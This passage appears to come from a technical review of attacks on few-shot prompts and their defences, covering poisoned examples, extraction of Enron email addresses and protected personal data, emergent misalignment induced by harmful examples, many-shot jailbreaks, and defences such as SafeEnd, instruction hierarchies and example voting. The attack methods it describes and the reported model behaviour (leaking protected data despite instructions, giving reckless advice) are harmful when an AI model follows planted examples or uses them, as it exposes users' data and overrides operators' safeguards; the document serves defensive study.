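Gao and colleagues tested whether false answers in the examples matter more for generation than false labels do for classification. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension and writing code, and counted an output as correct if it matched the reference answer exactly. They replaced a share of the answers in the datasets the examples came from. Some replacements were unrelated answers from a different task, and others were plausible but false answers that ChatGPT wrote.

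The table shows the scores when the software picked examples at random. SCIQ is a set of science questions with supporting passages. The averages are means of the six published results.

| Share of wrong answers | SCIQ, unrelated | SCIQ, plausible | Six tasks, unrelated | Six tasks, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 68.2 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| 20% | 59.2 | 64.6 | 30.6 | 33.7 |
| 40% | 44.2 | 58.4 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
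| 60% | 28.2 | 49.5 | 14.4 | 27.3 |

In one case, an example gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of an organ. The model also output "Earth" when asked for the smallest units of all living things, which looks like the copying that induction heads perform.

Gao and colleagues conclude that generation is much less robust to wrong examples than classification. The unrelated answers exaggerate the difference, because they also show the wrong kind of output. An example that answers a request for a computer command with a piece of trivia resembles Min and colleagues' random English words, which hurt classifiers too. Plausible wrong answers are more comparable to false labels, and their effect depended on the task. At 60%, they lowered scores by 19 points on SCIQ but by less than two on either coding task, perhaps because a wrong command still shows what a command looks like.

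The effect of wrong answers also depends on how the software picks the examples. On GeoQuery, one of the coding tasks, choosing examples by their similarity to the input raised the score from 28.0 to 44.2 when all answers were right. When 60% of the answers were unrelated, the same method scored 10.0, below the 14.1 of random choice. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification, where wrong labels hurt a small open model significantly when the examples were similar to the input but barely when they were random. Part of the apparent gap between generation and classification therefore comes from the choice of examples.

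An attacker would naturally choose plausible false answers because people are less likely to notice them. At a share of 20%, these answers lowered the average by only about two points. But that average is a poor guide to the effect of a targeted attack, in which the attacker plants a false answer next to the one question they care about.

### Email addresses

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues used examples in prompts to try to extract personal data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took about 3,300 names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the collapsed energy company. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the models' training data, so the researchers assumed it included these emails, as the training data of some open models did.

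Each prompt gave a person's name and asked for their email address. The examples paired other people's names with their real email addresses. In the main test, these addresses had the same domain (the part after the @) as the target's. When there were no examples, the prompt stated the domain instead. Wang and colleagues counted an output as a success if the first address in it was entirely correct.

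| Examples | GPT-3.5, sentence | GPT-4, sentence | GPT-3.5, form | GPT-4, form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21% | 18.80% | 5.01% | 21.28% |
| One | 7.48% | 31.88% | 30.06% | 32.71% |
| Five | 27.72% | 48.19% | 44.04% | 47.50% |

"Sentence" prompts gave the model a statement to complete, and "form" prompts had fields for the name and address. GPT-3.5 often answered the sentence version with "unknown" or "unavailable", which Wang and colleagues think may come from training against such requests. It largely stopped doing this when the prompt included five examples.

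When the examples came from other domains and the prompt didn't state the correct domain, neither model recovered more than 0.52% of the email addresses. With five examples, the part before the @ was still correct up to 22% of the time.

Wang and colleagues take the successes as a sign that the models had memorised the emails. But a model could also work out many of these addresses, because five colleagues' addresses show whether a company uses first names, initials or full names, and the model can apply that pattern to a new name. Another test in *DecodingTrust* left less room for this. It gave the models the text that came just before an address in the original email, and GPT-3.5 completed at most 5.23% of the addresses correctly and GPT-4 at most 3.97%. Those figures may understate memorisation, because the models often replied that they had too little information. Still, the 48.19% can't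 be read as the share of addresses that GPT-4 had memorised.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) warns that plausible personal data in an output isn't necessarily a leak of memorised data, and counts only addresses and phone numbers that match real ones. That check excludes invented addresses but not correct guesses, which may matter just as much as leaks to the people whose addresses appear. Running the same prompts for people whose emails were certainly not in the training data would show how many correct answers come from guessing.

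Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on later models in *aiXamine*, a platform for testing model safety. They used 400 queries based on the Enron corpus, with either no examples or five. The table shows the share of answers that disclosed the correct address, calculated from their scores.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0% | 4.5% |
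| Grok 3 | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0% | 53% |

GPT-4o's score of zero suggests an improvement over GPT-4, but the two tests may not be equivalent. Examples that shared the target's domain raised GPT-4's rate roughly a hundredfold, and Deniz and colleagues don't specify whether theirs did. Their examples probably did, because Gemini's and Grok's rates are far above GPT-4's without the domain. In that case, the zeros in the first column may only mean that the models had nothing to guess from. The score also treats a refusal and a wrong address alike, so GPT-4o may have either refused or answered wrongly.

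### Personal data in the conversation

In a second test, Wang and colleagues put personal data in the prompt, so the model did not need to have memorised them. The system message told the model to protect such data, the conversation history contained a person's details, and the user asked for them. This resembles a support assistant that can see one customer's file while talking to someone else. The 18 kinds of data included email addresses, passwords, credit card numbers and two invented categories, a "canary number" and a "canary code". The researchers tested each kind 100 times per setting.

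Without examples, GPT-4 protected all 18 kinds of personal information, while GPT-3.5 leaked several, including phone numbers and passwords. After one example in which the model answered a request for such information with the correct data, GPT-3.5 leaked every kind and GPT-4 leaked some, such as email addresses and phone numbers. After three such examples, both models leaked every kind.

The models didn't leak the data in every run. GPT-4 still disclosed less than GPT-3.5, and both protected strings of digits better than strings of letters. More importantly, the prompt still included the instruction to protect the data, but three examples of the opposite behaviour were enough to weaken its effect, even on the model that had followed it perfectly before.

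An attacker would need to get those examples into the prompt, for instance through a conversation history that the product accepts from the user's browser. The *aiXamine* results on later models concern the Enron addresses, so they don't show whether GPT-4o would protect data in the conversation.

### Bad advice and unrelated questions

The examples in the privacy tests led models to repeat the behaviour shown, but examples can also affect answers on other subjects. Researchers had noticed that models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues then found that examples in a prompt can cause it without changing the model's weights. They explain it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and report that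 instructions to put the context first made the effect stronger.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that benchmarked prompt injection) confirmed the effect on two models and examined what it depends on. In the main test, each prompt contained eight questions with harmful answers, all of them either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64 other questions. A second version of each prompt presented the same answers word for word as extracts from documents to consult.

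A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was free of harmful attitudes and advice) and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if

coherence ≥ 50 and alignment < 30

Under the first condition, gibberish doesn't count as harmful. It still counts toward the total number of outputs, so examples that only make the model produce gibberish can't raise the rate of harmful outputs.

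With documents in the prompt, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. With the answers as examples instead, the share was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten separate sets of eight examples, and the difference ranged from 11 to 44 points.

Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical risk, and a model that had only learned to give reckless advice might have failed those, so the researchers looked separately at 35 questions on subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. The rates of misaligned replies hardly changed, at 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents. But only about 60% of these questions drew more misaligned replies with examples than with documents.

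Other tests on the financial advice indicate that the model responds to a cue to continue the behaviour. Question-and-answer formatting had no effect when the prompt labelled the pairs as examples of what not to do. When the harmful answers appeared as a log of earlier replies, 3.9% of the new replies were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised this rate to 52.3%, and raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%.

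This refines the explanation by Afonin and colleagues, since both versions of the prompt contained the same advice and the model followed it in only one. It also means that harmful text is more dangerous in an example store than in a library of reference documents, because a few-shot prompt presents its examples as answers to imitate, which is the cue that Liu and colleagues identified.

The effect varies greatly between models. With Grok 4.1, the difference between examples and documents was 10.9 points for finance. Liu and colleagues also screened GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and some other open models, and report no difference for several of the models they tried. All eight examples in their main test were harmful. Someone who slips one bad reply in among honest ones controls much less of the prompt, and the test doesn't show how much effect that would have.

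Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a long series of harmful examples can overcome a model's refusals. In April 2026, researchers reported a related effect on GPT-5.4.

### Who scores the text?

An email address is either right or wrong, but whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. Studies with thousands of outputs usually leave it to another model, which makes mistakes of its own. Liu and colleagues had people score 320 replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. The judge model caught 85.1% of the replies that people considered misaligned (its sensitivity) and passed 98.9% of the others (its specificity). If p is the true rate, the judge should report about

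0.851 × p + (1 − 0.989) × (1 − p)

With the judge's errors, a true rate of 30% would come out as 26%, so the main result is, if anything, too low. Low rates would come out too high. A true rate of 1% would come out as 1.9%, and more than half of the reported cases would be false alarms. The judge's figures are therefore good evidence of a 30-point difference but couldn't establish that an attack had raised the rate from 0.5% to 1%.

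The judge did worse in a second check, on 80 replies from the follow-up experiments. A human rater confirmed all 14 replies the judge had flagged and found 20 more it had missed. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so it overstates how often the judge misses such replies. Deniz and colleagues warn that judges can misclassify text that differs in structure from their training text. Manipulated examples may produce that kind of text, because they change the form of the output along with its content.

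Some judges, such as LangSmith's evaluators, also take examples, so examples can influence the score as well as the text. Yoshida (2024) measured this influence in essay grading. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded 72 essays by learners of English on a five-point scale. Yoshida used 118 prompts, one without examples and the rest with one to three graded essays, which produced 50,976 ratings. Experts assigned all the example grades, so the study did not test falsified grades.

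Yoshida fitted a regression to the three-example prompts to separate the effect of the last example's grade from the effect of the mix of grades. The published coefficients imply that, for the same mix, ending with a low-graded essay instead of a high-graded one lowered GPT-3.5's ratings by an average of 0.27 to 0.38 points, depending on the version. For GPT-4, the largest such drop was about 0.06 points.

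The effect of the mix of grades in the examples was less predictable. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, adding low-graded examples slightly raised the ratings. Yoshida lists this under majority-label bias, but favouring the most common grade would have the opposite effect. The model may have rated an essay more highly because the examples beside it were weak. If so, someone who wanted higher grades from that version would gain more from planting poor essays with accurate grades than from planting good ones, as long as a poor essay didn't come last.

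## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

None of the defences below stops every attack with only minor drawbacks. Labelled examples of an attack can protect a classifier against texts that assert a false label, but not against texts that pose as examples. Splitting the examples into groups and taking a vote can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change the answer, but each answer then takes several model calls. Most published results come from attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence, so they probably overstate how well the defences work.

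### Before an example reaches the prompt

An operator can record where examples come from, review them, limit how many each contributor supplies, and store each customer's examples separately. There is little direct evidence on how much these measures help, so the argument for them is based mainly on how the attacks work.

A provenance record should name the author of an example's text separately from the person who chose its label. On a project that uses Dosu, for example, a stranger may write the bug report and a volunteer may label it. The record lets the operator delete everything from the same source once somebody notices a problem, but it doesn't keep bad examples out of the store. If the software also logs which examples it put in each prompt, the operator can find the answers that may be wrong.

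Reviewers can catch false labels by comparing each label with its text. They are less likely to catch ICLAttack's examples, whose labels are correct, or a set of genuine examples that someone has skewed by choosing which ones to submit.

Software that looks for odd wording gives mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely, against tokens they had added to film reviews from SST-2. ONION recovered 77.6% of the accuracy that Vicuna-7B had lost on negative reviews, 13.7% for LLaMA-13B and none for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos raised the text's perplexity much more than the added tokens did, so a filter or a grammar check is more likely to catch typos.

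The filter can also delete harmless words. When Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied it to the test inputs of a question-sorting task, accuracy on untampered questions fell from 97.2% to 71.8% (*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*).

A limit on examples per contributor works best if the software applies it when picking examples for a prompt. Suppose the store holds 1,000 examples and each contributor may add ten. An attacker then controls only 1% of the store, but a similarity search could still fill all five places in a prompt with their examples. If the software picks at most one example per contributor for each prompt, the attacker gets at most one of the five places, unless they have several accounts.

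Giving each customer a separate store keeps one customer's false corrections away from the others. It would also block MINJA, which needs users to share a memory, unless the attacker took over the victim's account. But each store is smaller, so a poisoned record competes with fewer honest ones, as in EHRAgent's original store of four records. Anyone who can add records to a new customer's store could therefore attack it easily while it holds only a handful of examples.

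### Showing the model what an attack looks like

He and colleagues tested defences against the three attacks in *ICL-Evader* and compared them with a score:

DE = ASRR − λ × AD, subject to AD ≤ 5%

ASRR is the fall in the attack success rate, and AD is the accuracy the classifier loses on untampered texts. With λ set to 1, a one-point loss of accuracy counts as much as a one-point fall in attack success.

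The most effective single defence tested includes attacked texts with their true labels among the prompt's examples. For instance, a toxic comment that claims to be harmless is labelled "toxic". In a prompt with 32 examples, three or four are attacked texts. Against attacks that assert a false label, this defence lowered the attack success rate on toxic comments from 62.2% to 4.6% and accuracy from 90.4% to 88.0%. Its score, the drop in success rate minus the drop in accuracy, is 57.6 − 2.4 = 55.2.

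| Task | Accuracy | Success: asserting a label | Success: posing as an example | Success: burying the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 90.4% → 88.0% | 62.2% → 4.6% | 88.4% → 88.4% | 83.2% → 26.2% |
| Illicit promotion | 90.9% → 89.7% | 95.5% → 51.7% | 95.7% → 95.7% | 47.9% → 0.6% |
| Sentiment | 94.6% → 92.5% | 95.3% → 5.8% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 95.3% → −2.6% |

The negative figure means that the classifier recognised more negative reviews under attack than it normally did.

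The defence had no effect on texts written to look like examples. The added examples can teach the model that a certain kind of text is harmful, but in this attack the model labels the harmless item after the harmful text, not the text itself.

Even the good results may not carry over to a new attack. He and colleagues used different texts for the prompt and the test, but the same attack method produced both, so the classifier had been given examples similar to the attacks it was tested on.

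### Warnings and random separators

He and colleagues also added a warning that the last message might contain false claims, extra examples or hidden text. They tried three lengths of warning and three positions. The best result was a 39.4-point fall for buried toxic comments. No warning had any effect on texts disguised as examples, and none helped against any attack on the sentiment classifier.

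Most warnings lowered accuracy by less than one point in the toxic-comment and sentiment tasks. In the illicit-promotion task, five of the nine combinations exceeded the 5% limit, and the worst lowered accuracy by 14.5 points.

Another defence targets text disguised as examples. The developer replaces readable cues such as "Question:" with random strings, so an outsider can't copy them. In their introduction, He and colleagues say this defence lowers the attack's success by up to 99.1%. Their results table contradicts this, showing no reduction from random strings alone in any of the 18 combinations of task, string length and tags around the test input. The attack had already worked with cues unlike the developer's, which makes this result less surprising. The tags also lowered accuracy on illicit promotion by 14 to 20 points.

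### Combining the three

Combining labelled attacks, a warning and random separators worked better. He et al. report two versions for toxic comments and illicit promotion, and one for sentiment. The table gives the remaining attack success rates, calculated from their published reductions.

| Task and version | Accuracy lost (points) | Asserting a label | Posing as an example | Burying the text |
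|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, first | 11.6 | 5.0% | −5.2% | −11.6% |
| Toxic comments, second | 4.2 | 8.8% | 88.4% | −11.6% |
| Illicit promotion, first | 11.0 | 13.5% | −4.3% | −4.4% |
| Illicit promotion, second | 7.1 | 65.4% | 63.4% | −4.4% |
| Sentiment | 2.5 | −4.5% | 42.5% | −4.7% |

According to the abstract, the combined defence mitigates all the attacks and reduces accuracy by less than 5%. Only the sentiment version comes close to this, and posing as an example still succeeds 42.5% of the time against it. The version for toxic comments that stays within the 5% limit does nothing against that attack. Both versions for illicit promotion exceed the limit.

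The negative rates may indicate another drawback. The classifier normally recognised 88.4% of toxic comments. When the attacker buried them in harmless text, the defended classifier recognised 100%, which is 11.6 percentage points more. It may have learned that any text with this structure is toxic, much as a model learns a trigger, because every attacked text among its examples had the harmful label.

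If so, it would also flag harmless comments that look like attacks. He and colleagues point out that assertive statements are common in ordinary messages. The accuracy figures don't measure this problem separately. A direct test would apply the same changes to harmless comments and count the false alarms.

All these defence results come from one classifier, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 examples. He and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.1 only to test attacks. Their released tool automatically adds their best combinations to a developer's prompt, but a developer using it with a GPT model would have to measure the protection and the loss of accuracy again.

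### Adding clean examples

If some of a prompt's examples may be bad, the developer can add others they trust. Zhou and colleagues tested this against their gradient-guided attack by placing a few clean examples either before or after four altered ones. The table shows accuracy on SST-2's negative reviews.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean examples first | Clean examples last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
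| OPT-6.7B | 93.8% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% |

They summarise the benefit as a recovery rate:

(accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) ÷ (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack)

For Llama 3.1 8B with the clean examples first, the recovery rate is (41.8 − 8.2) ÷ (91.6 − 8.2), or about 40%. The classifier still got more than half of the negative reviews wrong. Across two sets of film reviews, the recovery rate ranged from 40% to 86% with the clean examples first and from 0% to 63% with them last.

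When the altered examples were meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the result reversed, and clean examples worked better at the end than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed to refuse 62.0% of these requests without a defence, 66.4% with clean examples at the start, and 9.3% with clean examples at the end. Developers therefore can't assume that a position that works for one task will work for another.

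This defence needs trusted examples. A developer who has enough of them could leave out the untrusted ones. Mixing the two makes more sense when the trusted set is small and the untrusted examples cover cases it lacks.

Mo and colleagues tested clean examples against a different attack, in which the model is poisoned during training. They poisoned 10% of the training data for Llama 2 7B, then put five clean examples per label in each prompt. The most effective examples included explanations of their labels, written by ChatGPT. With these, the success rate of a rare-word trigger on SST-2 fell from 99.1% to 10.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 96.6% to 97.2%. A trigger sentence still succeeded 52.9% of the time.

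The loss of accuracy depended on the task. In the question-sorting task, the examples lowered the success rate of the attack that used an unusual sentence structure from 100% to 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 88.6%. Translating the questions into Chinese and back lowered the success rate less, to 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell only to 96.6%.

The trigger in these tests was in the model's weights, and every example in the prompt was clean. Poisoned examples would compete with the clean ones, so the study is only indirect evidence for prompts that contain both.

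### Examples and protective instructions

Developers often add an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* that examples can strengthen or weaken its effect. They compared protective system prompts that describe a role, such as a safe assistant, with ones that describe a task, such as producing safe answers. They tested several models with six jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

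Adding examples to a role prompt raised the rate of safe answers by 2.0% on average and 4.5% at most, but adding them to a task prompt lowered it by 6.6% on average and 21.2% at most. Models that reason before answering were more vulnerable to the jailbreaks and to this harmful effect of examples.

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. In their analysis, the share of attention on the instruction shrinks roughly in line with

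L₀ ÷ (L₀ + L_F)

where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F is the length of the examples. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of it once the developer added 450 tokens of examples.

However, the same dilution should affect a role prompt, so dilution alone can't explain the opposite results. The argument about roles also assumes that the examples show safe behaviour. An attacker's examples wouldn't, so developers can't rely on a role prompt to make poisoned examples beneficial.

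### One safe example at the end

A single safe example can counteract many harmful ones if it comes last. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that fill the prompt with harmful questions and answers before the real request. Its defence, SafeEnd, follows that request with one fixed exchange in which the model refuses a harmful question.

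On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this lowered the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o. The attack on Llama still succeeded 58.0% of the time when the same exchange was at the start of the prompt, and 42.5% when it was in the middle.

It is unclear how many harmful examples were in the prompts that produced the undefended figures. The main table gives 32, but the text on longer prompts gives 64 for Llama's 63.5%. The table may therefore show each model's worst result.

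SafeEnd's drawbacks were small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 harmful examples, compared with about 7.5 seconds for a defence that generates and ranks several replies. With SafeEnd, Llama's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused in one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On another test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

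Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the attack as a gradual drift in the model's hidden state. Each harmful example moves the representation of the request further from the region where the model refuses, and the safe example moves it back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Z(x) is the model's internal representation of the request x. A safe example placed after the request can't change Z(x), because these models process text from left to right. The example must instead affect what the model computes at the end of the prompt, just before it replies. That would also explain why the last position works best.

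The method doesn't transfer easily to the shop's classifier. A refusal is the right answer to any harmful request, so one closing example works for all of them, but no single label is right for every review. A closing example labelled Negative would probably push a model with recency bias towards Negative whatever the customer wrote. Contextual calibration could correct such a general push.

### Training models to rank their instructions

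Model providers can train a model to give some parts of a prompt more authority than others, so that it follows the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. OpenAI researchers proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared existing language models to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, no matter who supplied it.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. With k levels, the model has to learn k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairwise rankings, or ten for five levels. If instructions from two levels are compatible, the model should follow both.

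Training of this kind could help against text that poses as an example. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), a model learns to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked message as its argument. The model should then apply the higher-ranked instruction to the whole message, including any part that looks like an instruction. In the shop's case, it would classify everything the customer wrote as one text. But a fake example contains no instruction, so success against conflicting instructions wouldn't prove that the training works against fake examples.

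The ranking is not fully reliable even for ordinary conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can still give too much weight to a lower-ranked user request. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a training dataset meant to improve the behaviour of frontier models.

Even if a model obeyed the ranking perfectly, this would not protect against a poisoned example in the developer's own message. The ranking only orders instructions from different levels, and the example has the same rank as the developer's instruction. The two may not even conflict. An instruction to label reviews Positive or Negative is compatible with an example that labels a late delivery Negative, and nothing in the text shows that the firm wanted the opposite.

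The training may even make such an example more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to give text more influence when it has a privileged tag. They learn this partly from ordinary chat logs, where the assistant almost always follows the system prompt.

The developer could move the examples into a lower-ranked part of the prompt. A model that followed the ranking strictly might then give them less weight, but developers include examples to change the model's answers. Dosu's examples show the model what "enhancement" means at a particular company, and a model that treated them only as data might go back to the usual meaning.

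### Splitting the examples and taking a vote

An operator can also divide the examples among several prompts, so that each poisoned example affects only one prompt. The idea comes from work on poisoned training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that train separate models on separate parts of a dataset and let them vote, assuming that only a small share of the data is poisoned. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes guarantees for this kind of defence against an attacker who can insert, delete or modify data.

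For a few-shot classifier, the procedure would be:

1. Assign each example to one of t groups.
2. Build one prompt per group, with the same instruction and test input in each.
3. Run the model on every prompt, at temperature 0 so that the same prompt gives the same label.
4. Choose the label with the most votes.

Suppose the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b. If k examples are poisoned, they can affect at most k groups. The worst that an affected group can do is to move its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The winner is therefore safe if

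a − k > b + k, or k < (a − b) ÷ 2

If the shop has 45 examples in nine groups of five, and eight groups vote Negative while one votes Positive, the gap is 7, so k must be less than 3.5. Three poisoned examples could at worst change the vote to 5–4, and Negative would still win, but a fourth could make it 4–5. The guarantee therefore holds for up to three poisoned examples out of 45, or 6.7%.

The shop doesn't need to know whether any of its examples are already poisoned. If up to three are, replacing them with clean ones couldn't change the result, so the answer is the same one a clean set would have given. That answer may still be wrong, because the model can misjudge the review even with clean examples.

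Using more groups protects against more poisoned examples. A unanimous vote protects against at most four with nine groups and 22 with 45 groups. But with 45 groups, each prompt would contain only one example, which sometimes works worse than none.

How the software forms the groups also matters. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) splits a dataset in order, with the first few items in the first group, the next few in the second, and so on. If an attacker inserts an example near the start of the list, every later group changes and the bound no longer holds. The shop's software could avoid this by assigning each example to a permanent group when storing it.

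A similarity search over the whole store causes a related problem, because a poisoned example can displace a clean one in another group. Searching each group separately prevents this. The software could also put all of a contributor's examples in the same group. k would then be the number of dishonest contributors instead of the number of poisoned examples.

Voting requires one model call per group. Nine calls needn't cost nine times as much, because each example appears in only one call and only the instruction and the test input are repeated.

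The best evidence that voting works in practice comes from attacks on training data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker poisoned 10% of the human preference data used to train OLMo-1B, a small model. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, depending on its subject and the temperature, but at most 3% of the time against a vote of 20 models, each trained on a different part of the data. If every part contained some poisoned data, the bound guaranteed no protection against this attack, so voting can work better than its bound guarantees.

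Those models voted on every token, which would be slow and awkward with a hosted GPT model, but a one-word label needs only one vote. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a few-shot classifier would lose by splitting its examples.

Voting offers no protection if the attack is in the test input, because that text goes into every prompt. Voting among several answers to one prompt gives no guarantee either, since they all depend on the same poisoned examples, and it didn't stop BadChain.

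### Attackers who know about the defence

He and colleagues looked for the strongest version of each attack on the undefended classifier, then used that version against every defence. If S(A, d) is the success rate of attack A against defence d, they measured

S(A*, d), where A* is the attack with the highest S(A, no defence)

An attacker who knew about the defence would look for the attack with the highest success rate against it, S(A, d). That rate can't be lower than the measured one, and it may be much higher.

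Repeating the search would have been feasible, since for asserted labels it covered 96 settings per task (eight claim counts, two positions and six wordings). A harder test would add wording that isn't in the defender's labelled examples. An outsider who can't query the shop's classifier could still run such a search on a copy, because the defence tool is public.

Neither clean examples nor SafeEnd was tested against attacks adapted to the defence. Zhou and colleagues learned their added tokens without clean examples in the prompt. An attacker who expected clean examples could search for tokens that work even with them in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used two multi-turn attacks, but they didn't adapt any of their attacks to SafeEnd's closing safe example.

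The voting bound holds even against attackers who know exactly how the groups work, because it makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples contain. Their best response is to plant more examples. In the 8–1 vote above, a fourth poisoned example could be enough to change the result, so the shop would also need to limit how many examples one person can add under different names.

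## What does measured accuracy tell the operator of such a pipeline?

No defence stops every attack, so the operator also needs a way to notice the ones that succeed. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect them, because it barely changes when an attack affects only a small part of the traffic, even if the attack works every time. Accuracy is more useful for deciding whether a pipeline needs examples at all, since on some tasks they improve a recent GPT model's accuracy by only about one point.

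### An attack that costs less than one point

Suppose a website runs 10,000 posts through the toxic-comment classifier that He and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B and 32 examples, and 500 of the posts are toxic. In their tests, the classifier's recall on toxic comments was 88.4%, and it wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). If π is the share of posts that are toxic, then

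accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Now suppose that 100 of the 500 toxic posts use an attack that always works. The classifier misses all 100, plus 11.6% of the other 400.

| | No attack | A fifth of toxic posts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts missed | 58 | 146 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 722 | 722 |
| Posts flagged in total | 1,164 | 1,076 |
| Recall | 88.4% | 70.7% |
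| Accuracy | 92.2% | 91.3% |

The attack multiplies the number of missed posts by 2.5 but lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points. The drop in accuracy equals π × a × recall, where π is the share of posts that are toxic and a is the share of toxic posts that use the attack, so it is small whenever toxic posts are rare.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on live posts as in the test, that the attackers are a random fifth of those who post toxic material, and that they don't post more once they succeed. The 5% and the fifth are invented. An attack that always works is plausible for this classifier, since disguising comments as examples reduced its recall on toxic comments to zero.

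A filter that flagged nothing would be 95.0% accurate on the same posts, which is higher than the real filter's accuracy with or without the attack. He et al. avoided this problem by testing on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, and 92.1% of the comments flagged in their test were toxic. On the website's real traffic, that share would fall to 38% (442 of 1,164).

The operator needs far fewer labelled posts to detect the attack from recall than from accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator would have to label about 15,000 posts from before the attack and 15,000 from after it. Detecting the fall in recall takes about 80 toxic posts from each period, which a random sample of 1,600 posts should contain.

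That sample must include posts the classifier let through. Moderators who check only flagged posts never see the hateful posts it missed, and the drop from 1,164 flags to 1,076 could just mean that fewer hateful posts appeared that day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used this kind of sample, measuring GPT-5.1's precision (the share of flagged posts that are really hateful) and recall on representative sets of tweets.

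### One poisoned example in a hundred

The formula for the chance of at least one bad reply also gives the share of prompts that contain a poisoned example. If 1% of a large store is poisoned and the software draws 16 examples at random for each prompt, about 15% of prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁶) will contain at least one poisoned example. With 32 examples per prompt, the share is about 28%.

A model may still answer correctly when its prompt contains one poisoned example. Only about 1.1% of the 16-example prompts would contain two or more, and practically none would contain the eight that *DecodingTrust* used in most of its trigger tests. Random selection therefore protects well against attacks that need several poisoned examples in the same prompt.

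The 15% is also based on a new draw of examples for every prompt. If the developer draws 16 examples once and keeps them, there is a 15% chance that every prompt contains a poisoned example and an 85% chance that none does.

The estimate fails when similarity search picks the examples, because the chance of including a poisoned one then depends on the test input. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's reviews are complaints about late kettles, and an attacker has planted enough close imitations to fill every example slot in the prompts for those complaints. Prompts for other reviews will almost never contain a poisoned example. Only 0.5% of all prompts are affected, far below 15%, but the attack on its chosen target is much stronger. AgentPoison's planted records worked this way.

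### Mistakes that arrive together

A classifier's ordinary mistakes may be spread over many products and topics, but a poisoned example tends to cause the same mistake on every input that retrieves it. The attack above would affect 50 of 10,000 reviews. If the classifier labels them all Positive, accuracy falls by at most 0.5 percentage points, but the shop's count of late-kettle complaints drops from 50 to zero. Fifty mistakes spread across the catalogue would hardly change the complaint count for any one product.

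A random test can easily miss such a group. In a sample of 200 reviews, the chance of finding no late-kettle complaints is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. If the sample contains only one, its wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

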